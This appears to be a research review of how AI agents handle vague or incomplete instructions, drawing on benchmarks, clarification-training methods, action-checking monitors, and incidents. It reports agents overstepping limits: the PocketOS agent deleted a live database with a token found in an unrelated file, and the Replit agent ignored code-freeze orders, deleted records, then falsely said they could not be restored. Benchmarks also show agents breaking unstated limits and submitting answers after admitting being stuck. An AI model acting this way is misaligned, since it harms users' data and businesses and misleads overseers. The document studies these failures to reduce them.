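The paper's headline figure, that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, also covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 and Haiku in Claude Code each crossed a boundary in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in 48%, so DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all its runs and Haiku in 27.0%. DeepSeek-v4 also had the most safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs, so a test that counted only successes would have ranked it first.

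The warning about wider damage barely changed how often agents acted. In the dragon example, a more harmful ambush should make the receiver more reluctant to attack, and by the same reasoning agents should have acted less often when a mistake could spread to other people. Part of the explanation may be that half the wordings at each level of damage had a fairly clear target, and a clear instruction is worth following even on a shared system. The warning was also only a phrase, and the files in the container were the same with or without it, so an agent that looked around would have found nothing to confirm the danger.

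The type of task mattered more than the warning. On most kinds of task, 14% to 38% of runs had overscope errors. The rate was 60% for tasks that controlled deployment and traffic, and 77% for those involving infrastructure and monitoring, though the second figure comes from only a handful of tasks. Deleting a branch affects one object, but changing an alert rule or a traffic route can affect every service that depends on it.

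### Why a missing target prompts a question

Agents that did not act almost always asked a question or stopped after describing what they would do, rather than refusing outright. How often they asked depended mainly on the model. Haiku asked in 38% of runs in OpenCode and 45% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex but only 11% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking the user a more obvious option.

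Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but a vaguer purpose had a less consistent effect. With Haiku in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose from 30% at the clearest purpose to 34% and then 63%, but fell to 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues attribute this difference to what the agent can see. An agent told to delete "the old one" can list three branches and ask which one the user meant, whereas "sort it out" gives it no such list and no obvious question to ask. A warning about damage doesn't point to a missing fact either, and Haiku's rate of asking rose only from 42% to 47% when the damage could spread.

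This explanation is plausible but untested. The vaguer purposes also came with hints that the system was in live use, so purpose was not the only thing that changed. Haiku still asked more often about the vaguest purpose than about the clearest one.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished vague details from missing ones. It had 48 tasks, each with a full instruction and six weaker versions in which the goal, the context or the limits were either vague or absent. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask questions but received no answers.

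| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
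| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column estimates how agents would perform if their questions were answered. For every run in which an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with that agent's average under the full instruction. The estimate therefore can't rise by more than the share of runs in which agents asked. It rises by 24 points when the goal is missing, so agents asked in at least 24% of those runs. They do ask about purpose when the instruction gives none. When the goal is vague, the estimate rises by less than 7 points. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with a vague one, but the estimate reverses that order.

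Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly noticed in *LHAW* that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting it, because they often confidently assumed the wrong file. A missing detail is easier to notice. "Clean up the old branch" is risky for the same reason, because it seems complete but doesn't specify which branch.

### Limits that nobody stated

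Agents without stated limits finished slightly more tasks than agents with the full instruction, and every run that finished broke a rule. A user who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong. The estimate in the last column also implies that agents rarely asked about limits. A gain of 3.2 points means they asked in roughly 4% of runs, if those runs would otherwise have succeeded about as often as usual.

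The standard behind the 0% is harsher than it looks, because agents were scored on rules that nobody had told them. Huang and colleagues also tempted agents to break these rules. In a scheduling task, the full instruction forbids access to certain profiles. The vague version rules out only clearly secret material and describes the tools that open the profiles as resources for the job. A person given the same tools might well have used them. Without results from people on the same tasks, we can't tell how many of the violations a sensible colleague would have avoided.

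But people do leave limits out, as the US commanders often did in their intent statements, so an agent that respects only written limits will often act without any.

### What a question recovers

LHAW measures how much a missing detail lowers an agent's performance and how much of that loss the agent can recover by asking. Pu and colleagues took instructions from three existing benchmarks and had a language model mark the removable details, rating how essential each one was and how easily an agent could guess it. They deleted one or two details, then ran agents on the shortened instructions. In some versions every attempt failed, in others the outcome varied, and in a third group the agents reliably worked out what was missing. They threw out versions that had become a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" turns into "find all users". This left 285 shortened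 instructions.

On the 100 tasks that involved using various online tools, five models solved 87% to 100% of the original versions in at least one of three attempts. They solved 39% to 47% when details were missing, and 65% to 78% when they could question a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 47%, then rose to 78%.

The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the material. They kept only tasks that three of the five models had already solved, so those three score 100% on the originals. Some of those successes would not have repeated even with the full instructions. They also chose half of the shortened instructions from those on which every trial had failed, and a different mix would have changed the average loss. The recovery is easier to trust because it is measured on the same models with the same shortened instructions.

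Asking helped less in other tests. In a simulated office, it added only 4 to 7 points. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and scored 79% whether or not it could ask. Sonnet may have scored higher than GPT-5.2 without asking because it found more of the answers in the code.

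Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When told the user was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two-thirds of the gain with fewer than half as many questions, so it was somewhat able to pick the most useful ones.

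An agent can also miss a gap because it hasn't yet reached the part of the task where the gap appears. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, and many of the gaps appear only once the agent is at work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database seems complete until the agent finds that nothing defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will miss most of these gaps.

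Trinh and colleagues score questions by combining two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking about everything. For example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

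Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86% to 17%. On software repairs, all four models solved less than 10% of the tasks when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents almost never solve without asking, so these figures measure how well agents ask when they must. Everyday instructions often make asking less necessary. Agents also sometimes failed after noticing a gap. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reports that in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

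### When the answer is already in the project

Asking the user a question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't realised this, but an agent could find it out by reading the logs.

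Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks on this pattern, 40 in software and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files, records or test runs, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them. Eight leading models met all five requirements on the first try in 61% to 83% of tasks when the instruction was complete, but in 3% to 28% when it was partial. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%.

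The drop looks steeper when success means meeting all five requirements. The share of individual requirements that the models met fell by 23 to 43 points, which is still a large loss given that the missing information was available. In an audit of 100 failed attempts by twelve models, the agent had mishandled the evidence in 72. In 25 of those, it made up a rule in place of one that the project documented. In another 21, a test the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

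In these tasks, asking more questions is not always the right response. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and found that 56% of the opening instructions lacked something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have come from the project. By that estimate, an agent could fill about half the gaps by searching the project more carefully but would need the user to fill the rest, so it has to judge whether to search or ask.

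### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Agents that search the web and write long reports seldom show that they have noticed missing information. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) shortened questions from three benchmarks by removing the scope (such as a period or place), replacing technical terms with general ones, and dropping any stated preferences about the answer. They then sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing. The table gives the results for about 500 questions with all such details removed. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 against what the original question asked for.

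| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice | Score, full question | Score, shortened question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Scores fell by between 26% and 53% on the second benchmark and by between 40% and 45% on the third, where DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time. GPT-5.4 asked questions most often, which may have lowered its score, since a question contains little that a grader can give credit for.

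Shortening the questions did not make the citations less accurate. When Wen and colleagues removed the words about tonsil surgery from a question on using an inhaled drug to control bleeding, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the references in such a report would find that they supported it about as well as usual, and might not realize that it answered a different question.

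Some of the change in scores is due to chance. In another example, "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" in the question. DR Tulu still wrote about sodium hydroxide and zeolite, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

In three of the four kinds of shortened question, scores fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because agents notice the worst gaps, so those questions were harder to begin with. Stating an assumption still gives the reader a chance to spot the mistake, a benefit the scores don't measure. This helps less when an agent deletes things, because the user may read the assumption only after the branch is gone.

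### Simulated users and single answers

The users in these tests are unusually helpful. In LHAW, the simulated user has the original instruction and knows exactly which details are missing. In HiL-Bench, any question about a real gap gets the exact answer at once. Real users may be away from their desks, misunderstand the question or confidently give a wrong answer, as we would expect from the experiments on overrated clarity. The measured gains from asking are therefore probably close to the best case.

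Most of the scoring also assumes one correct answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may occasionally do something defensible that UnderSpecBench doesn't credit. An agent that archived the old branch instead of deleting it would be safe by most people's standards, but would not count as a safe success. Stewart made the same objection to the study of company commanders.

UnderSpecBench also turns off the confirmation step that many people leave on. A user asked to confirm could have stopped some of the wrong deletions, but how many is uncertain, because users tend to approve requests without checking them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, though most of those commands were presumably harmless.

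The shortened wordings seem fairly realistic, at least for research questions. Wen and colleagues modelled theirs on 176 questions that three junior researchers had first asked vaguely and then made more precise. When GPT-4o was shown pairs of vague questions, one written by a person and one by their program, it identified the program's version only 54% to 58% of the time. However, three researchers are a small sample of the people who use such agents.

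### The newest models

UnderSpecBench tested small or inexpensive models that others have since outperformed. The best evidence on newer models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 100 paid jobs from the freelancing site Upwork into tests. The agent first asks a simulated client as many questions as it chooses, then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every check in 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%. With only 100 jobs, those differences could be due to chance.

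Li and colleagues measured how much asking questions helped two cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the jobs with no questions, 49% after questioning the client and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The 6% is low partly because the checks run each program in a fixed way, so an agent that never learned the expected format fails even if its software works. The difference between 49% and 75% is more informative because it shows that, even with unlimited questions, Luna didn't find out or use everything it needed. Luna was told to ask questions, so the test doesn't show whether it would have noticed the missing requirements unprompted.

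HiL-Bench does test that, and scores there have risen quickly. Scale Labs lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. In April, no model solved more than 24% of tasks overall. Models did better on the database half, but the best results there were 39% of tasks solved and an Ask-F1 of 57.5%, so the new scores are higher than the old ones on either measure. Trinh and colleagues had already shown that training could make a small model better at asking. But neither HiL-Bench nor SWE-Clar gives an agent three similar branches and lets it delete the wrong one, so the newer models may ask better questions and still act just as quickly on "the old one".

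## Trials of methods that make agents ask, check or stop

An agent told to delete "the old one" could ask which branch the user means or search the project for clues. A second program could stop any deletion that the instruction doesn't support. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly without real users.

### What a question gains

A question helps if the answer narrows down what the user might mean. Information gain is the drop in entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, that the agent can expect from the answer:

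Information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

Suppose a project has four old branches, two of them Alex's, and the user is equally likely to mean any of them. The uncertainty is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Asking "Is it one of Alex's?" gains 1 bit, because either answer leaves two branches. Asking "Is it alex/login-test?" gains only about 0.8 bits on average, because three times out of four the answer is no and three branches remain. Asking "Which branch?" gains both bits if the user names one, while "Can you tell me more?" may gain nothing.

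Information gain ignores how much harm a mistake would do. An agent about to delete a branch may gain one bit by asking whether the branch holds unfinished work, and one bit by asking whether to report the deletion by email or chat, but only the first question could prevent harm. The expected value of asking, as in the dragon example, also takes the payoffs into account.

### Teaching agents when and how to ask

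When users can reply in free text, an agent can't work out the gain from every possible question in advance. CIGAsk, a training method from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead measures how much a reply helped after it arrives. One of its training questions asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with the user's reply and without it:

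Reward for a question = 0.3 × ln(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

If asking "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability from 50% to 90%, the reward is 0.3 × ln(1.8) ≈ 0.18. If the agent asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeats the request, the probability stays at 50% and the reward is zero.

This reward teaches the agent how to ask. Another teaches it when to ask, using labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

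| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On these numbers alone, asking is the better choice whenever the chance that the request is ambiguous exceeds one in three. The agent gets zero for rightly not asking, which makes it readier to ask. If it got 0.3 instead, the threshold would be one in two. The threshold does not depend on whether a mistake would give a wrong figure or delete someone's work.

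For the financial questions, the table shows how often agents asked and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Every row except the last uses Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, free to ask or answer | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
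| CIGAsk without the reward for how to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk on another model, Gemma-2-9B | 81% | 3% | 0.77 |

The untrained agent asked more often when the request was clear than when it was ambiguous. CIGAsk largely corrected this, but Qwen still asked about 26% of clear requests. Because only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly 61% of the requests Qwen asked about were already clear. The figure for Gemma is about 17%, so the method does not always lead to so many needless questions. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between rows might not recur.

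Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, based on how much the user's reply to a question raises the probability of the user's true goal. They train a small, separate model that monitors an agent during customer-service tasks and asks the user questions. Training needs no labels for ambiguity, because staying silent earns zero and a distracting question can earn a negative reward.

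With a trained questioner that asked 1.2 questions per task, the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. With an untrained model over four times the size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%. The gain was modest partly because knowing the user's intent could add little. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner and only 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start.

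The two methods use different models to score the questions. Deng and colleagues use the current estimates of the model they are training, and its rewards rose steadily. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of their model. When they used the current estimates of the model in training instead, the answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61.

A prompt can also improve the timing of an agent's questions without training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) points out that a single confidence score mixes two problems. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because many shirts look alike, or because the user never gave a colour. Matsnev's prompt makes the agent separately rate its confidence in the next action and the incompleteness of the request. The agent then asks for clarification if incompleteness reaches 0.5.

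Matsnev tested five models on household and shopping tasks, half of which were missing details. On the household tasks, the average F1 for asking about the incomplete tasks rose from 0.39 with a single score to 0.68 with two scores. But DeepSeek-v3.2, which already asked about most of the incomplete tasks, began asking about more of the complete ones, and its success rate fell from 54% to 23%.

Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this to "capability dilution", in which the model reasons about whether the request is complete and neglects the task. Each method had only about 2,500 runs, so a drop that small could be chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32% to 19% on simulated websites is less likely to be chance.

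### Checking before changing anything

Some gaps don't require a question. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already holds three other items. An agent that orders the whole cart buys those too. If it looks in the cart first, it can remove them without bothering the user.

ACCORD separates actions that only read information from those that change something. Before the first agent makes each change, a second agent receives the proposed action, the instruction and the history. It picks out relevant facts that the first agent has already seen, looks up missing ones with read-only commands, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the first agent sees the conflicting evidence and proposes a different action.

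On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 73.4% to 84.2%. Most of GPT-5-mini's gain came from telling the first agent to explore and to inspect contents instead of guessing them, which alone raised its success rate to 60.4%. The second agent added another 2.2 points on these tasks and 6.0 on the easier ones.

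GPT-5-mini's success rate fell to 40.1% when it criticised and revised its own proposed actions without looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues found that it often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps.

In 11 of 30 failed AppWorld runs, GPT-5-mini lacked information it could have looked up, and in 10 it overlooked information it already had. Asking the user would have been a poor remedy for either problem. An agent can check facts in its environment, such as whether a branch holds unmerged work or which apps store a payment card, but only the person can supply a preference or a decision that nobody wrote down. If two finished branches are equally old, for example, searching won't show which one the user meant.

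ACCORD has no step for asking the user in such a case. It also limits the number of rejections. Once the agent reaches that limit, its next action goes ahead even if the checker objects, so the agent could still delete the wrong branch.

A better design would search first and ask when further searching is unlikely to help. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show how to calculate that point. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

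p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.5 and α is 0.7, the first search succeeds 35% of the time. The chance drops to 16% for the second search and 6% for the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

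### Stopping actions that the request doesn't support

Neither asking nor checking helps if the agent is confidently wrong about what the user wants. ProvenanceGuard, a program by She and colleagues, intercepts each action that would change something and tries to trace it back to the request. It applies three tests:

- **Tool:** the tool must suit the step that the agent says it is carrying out.
- **Values:** each name, amount or other detail must follow from the request or from earlier results. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850, but $300 fails if the user wrote $30.
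- **Interpretation:** a language model that can't see the proposed action lists the actions that would fit the request. If more than one fits, the program blocks the action, and the agent can then ask the user.

The instruction "Delete the old one" would fail the last test because it fits several possible deletions equally well. Hiding the proposed action keeps the language model from simply finding reasons to approve it.

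She and her colleagues tested the program on recorded runs and compared it with asking a language model, in a single prompt, whether the action matched the user's intent. The figures are averages over 11 language models.

| Recorded runs | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 148 bad runs, mostly on incomplete requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed, of 62 bad runs on workplace tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
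| Stopped, of 34 justified runs | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Stopped, of 326 successful workplace runs | 31.2% | 13.0% |

ProvenanceGuard is best at detecting incomplete requests. Some of the successful workplace runs also had incomplete requests, and the agent may have succeeded by guessing well, so not every stop in the last row was a mistake.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most actions are probably fine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad. At the rates in the first and third rows, the program would stop 49 of the bad runs and about 138 justified ones, so nearly three in four stops would be false alarms. Users who see that many false alarms may start approving actions without reading them. But the rate for justified runs is uncertain because it comes from only 34 cases.

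The program also relies on the agent's own plan, so if the agent has misread the task, the program can approve an action that fits the mistaken plan. It doesn't check text that the agent writes, such as the body of an email. On the two faster set-ups, it took about three to seven seconds per run. That delay is tolerable before an agent deletes a branch but too long during an in-game fight over the dragon.

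### Needless questions and stated assumptions

Questions take the user's time and can delay the work. Pu and colleagues count three kinds of over-asking: repeating a question, asking for something the task already states, and asking many questions for little improvement.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn written briefs into specifications for software that designs the shape of mechanical parts. Allowing questions corrected all six of the main model's remaining misreadings, but also led to 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Restricting questions to details the agent had marked as assumptions removed the needless questions, but lost three correct results because the agent didn't ask about some of the details it had marked.

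Forcing an agent to ask questions doesn't make the questions useful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents with simulated users, required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task. Task completion didn't clearly improve for any type of task, and the agent took 6 to 13 more steps on average. Deng and colleagues similarly found that success peaked when the agent was allowed a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose. They suspect that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

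When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent can also delay the others' work. Wang and colleagues show that no rule that scores each question on its own can always give the best order for answering them. Their method accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume that every answer is correct.

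An agent can instead state an assumption and carry on. OpenAI's guidance for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), recommends this for trivial details, which the user can then correct. It advises more caution when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a financial transaction or a text to the wrong person.

Stated assumptions are a weak warning sign, though. In the mechanical-design study, the agents noted an assumption in five of the six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of the 41 right ones. Specifications with such a note were wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 4% for those without one, so a user who checked every note would catch most of the errors but find nothing wrong in about four of every five checks.

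### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these trials had no real users. A language model played the user in the tests of CIGAsk and in those by Deng and colleagues. In Matsnev's tests, the agent received the complete goal whenever it asked for clarification, however it phrased the request. ACCORD didn't consult a user. Because ProvenanceGuard checked recordings, She and colleagues couldn't measure whether people would resolve its stops correctly.

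The results depend heavily on the quality of the user's replies. Li and colleagues repeated their training with a smaller language model as the user, and its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The trained agent then asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%, and the score for answers that followed a question fell from 0.77 to 0.54.

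The best evidence from real people shows a different drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Everyone got one correct answer and two that each broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one week.

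| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the agent's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked the agent's answers less carefully. They also accepted more of those answers, which was partly reasonable because the answers followed preferences they had just given, while the other group's preferences were filled in at random. But that doesn't justify accepting an answer that broke a requirement still on the screen.

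The experiment included the errors by design, so it doesn't show whether questions do more harm than good overall. At these acceptance rates, asking must prevent more than a quarter of the errors to reduce the number of wrong answers people accept. For example, if 20% of answers were wrong without questions, people would accept a wrong answer 7.8% of the time. With questions, the rate would be the same if 15% of answers were wrong.

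People were also more likely to miss errors in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of wrong answers when the error was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. If an agent asks which branch to delete, then deletes that branch from the shared server as well as the user's own machine, the user may be less likely to notice the extra deletion because the agent asked.

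## Records of AI teammates and agents in use

In June 2026, players of the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds could team up with PUBG Ally, an AI squadmate that took spoken requests. Krafton, the game's developer, ran the public beta for two weeks. Like other records of AI teammates in everyday use, the beta's records show what people asked for and what the AI did, but nobody controlled the conditions.

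### An AI squadmate in a public beta

In an interview with NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology, two Krafton employees explained how Ally works. Software on the player's computer transcribes each request and passes it to a language model with 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model can't see the screen, so it calls tools that describe parts of the match in plain text, such as its own health and ammunition, its teammate, nearby items or the fighting. It then produces speech for the player and actions for the game to carry out. Events in the match can also prompt it to speak or act, so Ally can loot, fight and move around without constant instructions, as NVIDIA's launch announcement notes.

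A separate program, a branching set of rules called a behaviour tree, handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, so Ally can return fire without waiting for the language model. Krafton also tested models on remote servers, but their replies often came too late for a fight. The split may cause trouble with orders that set limits, such as "hold fire". Ally may already have fired by the time the order has been transcribed, processed by the language model and passed to the behaviour tree.

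Krafton made requests easier to interpret by limiting the beta to one map, Sanhok, and one mode, in which each person paired up with an AI. A vague request has fewer possible meanings when there are fewer places and objects it could refer to. The developers listed the items that Ally could use, those it could only recognise and those that didn't exist in this mode. A larger model produced example responses from this material, and the small model learned to imitate them. Success on Sanhok doesn't show how Ally would perform in the rest of the game.

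Ally also remembers a player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots and earlier matches. One tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match it looked for one without being asked, because the preference had become common ground. But "look out for a Beryl" doesn't specify how long the request lasts. A player who wanted the rifle for only one match would have to notice that Ally had treated the request as permanent, then cancel it.

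The interview is an engineering account and has no figure for how often Ally did what a player meant. Krafton refined Ally using surveys, comparisons between versions and feedback from over a thousand players, but published only a few favourable comments. The Honor of Kings experiment, by contrast, counted wins and commands followed.

The few independent reports are less favourable. AllThings.How, a website of how-to guides, describes Ally marking an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees, then saying there were no enemies in sight when several were clearly visible. Ally also reported that a supply crate had gone when it was still there, and did not fire while an enemy shot at point-blank range. TechRadar's writer was also unimpressed at the launch.

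These lapses aren't clearly misread requests, and one website's experience isn't enough to establish how common they are. Some may come from the text descriptions. Krafton trained the model to rely only on these descriptions for facts about the current match, so if a description omits an enemy, the model will respond that no enemy is there, even when the player can see one. A two-word call about that enemy would then fail even if the model interpreted the words correctly.

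### PocketOS, 2026

An agent with access to a company's systems can stop the company from working, which is more serious than a squadmate's mistake losing a match. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. The firm's founder, Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

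The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds.

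When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, a member of its staff, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The main harm was therefore the disruption, which lasted about 30 hours according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

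Another Railway customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains to that customer that a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent directly by a program had no such grace period. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

### Replit, 2025

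In July 2025, an agent from the software-building service Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database. Fast Company, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that Lemkin had spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He had then told it to freeze the code, which normally means making no further changes.

SaaStr, the business community for which Lemkin was building the app, reports eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code during the freezes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It presumably mistook the empty results for a fault that it should repair. Lemkin's team also wrongly assumed that the test and live versions of the app had separate databases, when they shared one.

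The agent then claimed that it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin recovered it manually, Fortune reports.

That false claim is a good reason to distrust what agents write about their own mistakes. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model asked why it did something will usually produce a plausible answer, whether or not that answer describes the actual cause. The PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed fits the commands it sent, but several other explanations would fit them too.

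### Vague orders, ignored orders and too much access

Ji and colleagues attribute the PocketOS deletion partly to a vague instruction, arguing that the user meant the agent to stay within staging but the instruction didn't enforce this. But if the agent's statement is right, it already assumed it was working in staging, so a reminder to stay there might not have prevented the deletion. The agent had also gone beyond its task before it chose the wrong volume, because nobody had asked it to delete any volume. Crane doesn't quote the original instruction, so outsiders can't judge how clear it was.

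Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but takes steps the user wouldn't approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. Using a token it happened to find was overeager, and assuming the volume served only staging was a mistake. Clearer instructions would do little to prevent either, since few users would think to forbid a step so unrelated to the task.

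Another explanation is that the agents disregarded their instructions. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover a storage volume. A colleague who understood the rule's purpose would still have applied it to a database. An agent therefore has to infer the intent behind its limits as well as behind its task.

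The Replit case fits this explanation better, because Lemkin had stated the limit many times. "Code freeze" refers to code rather than data, but the agent ignored the freeze for code as well. However, Lemkin's team had been working with the agent for more than 100 hours, and SaaStr's account doesn't establish whether the warnings were still in the text the model was using.

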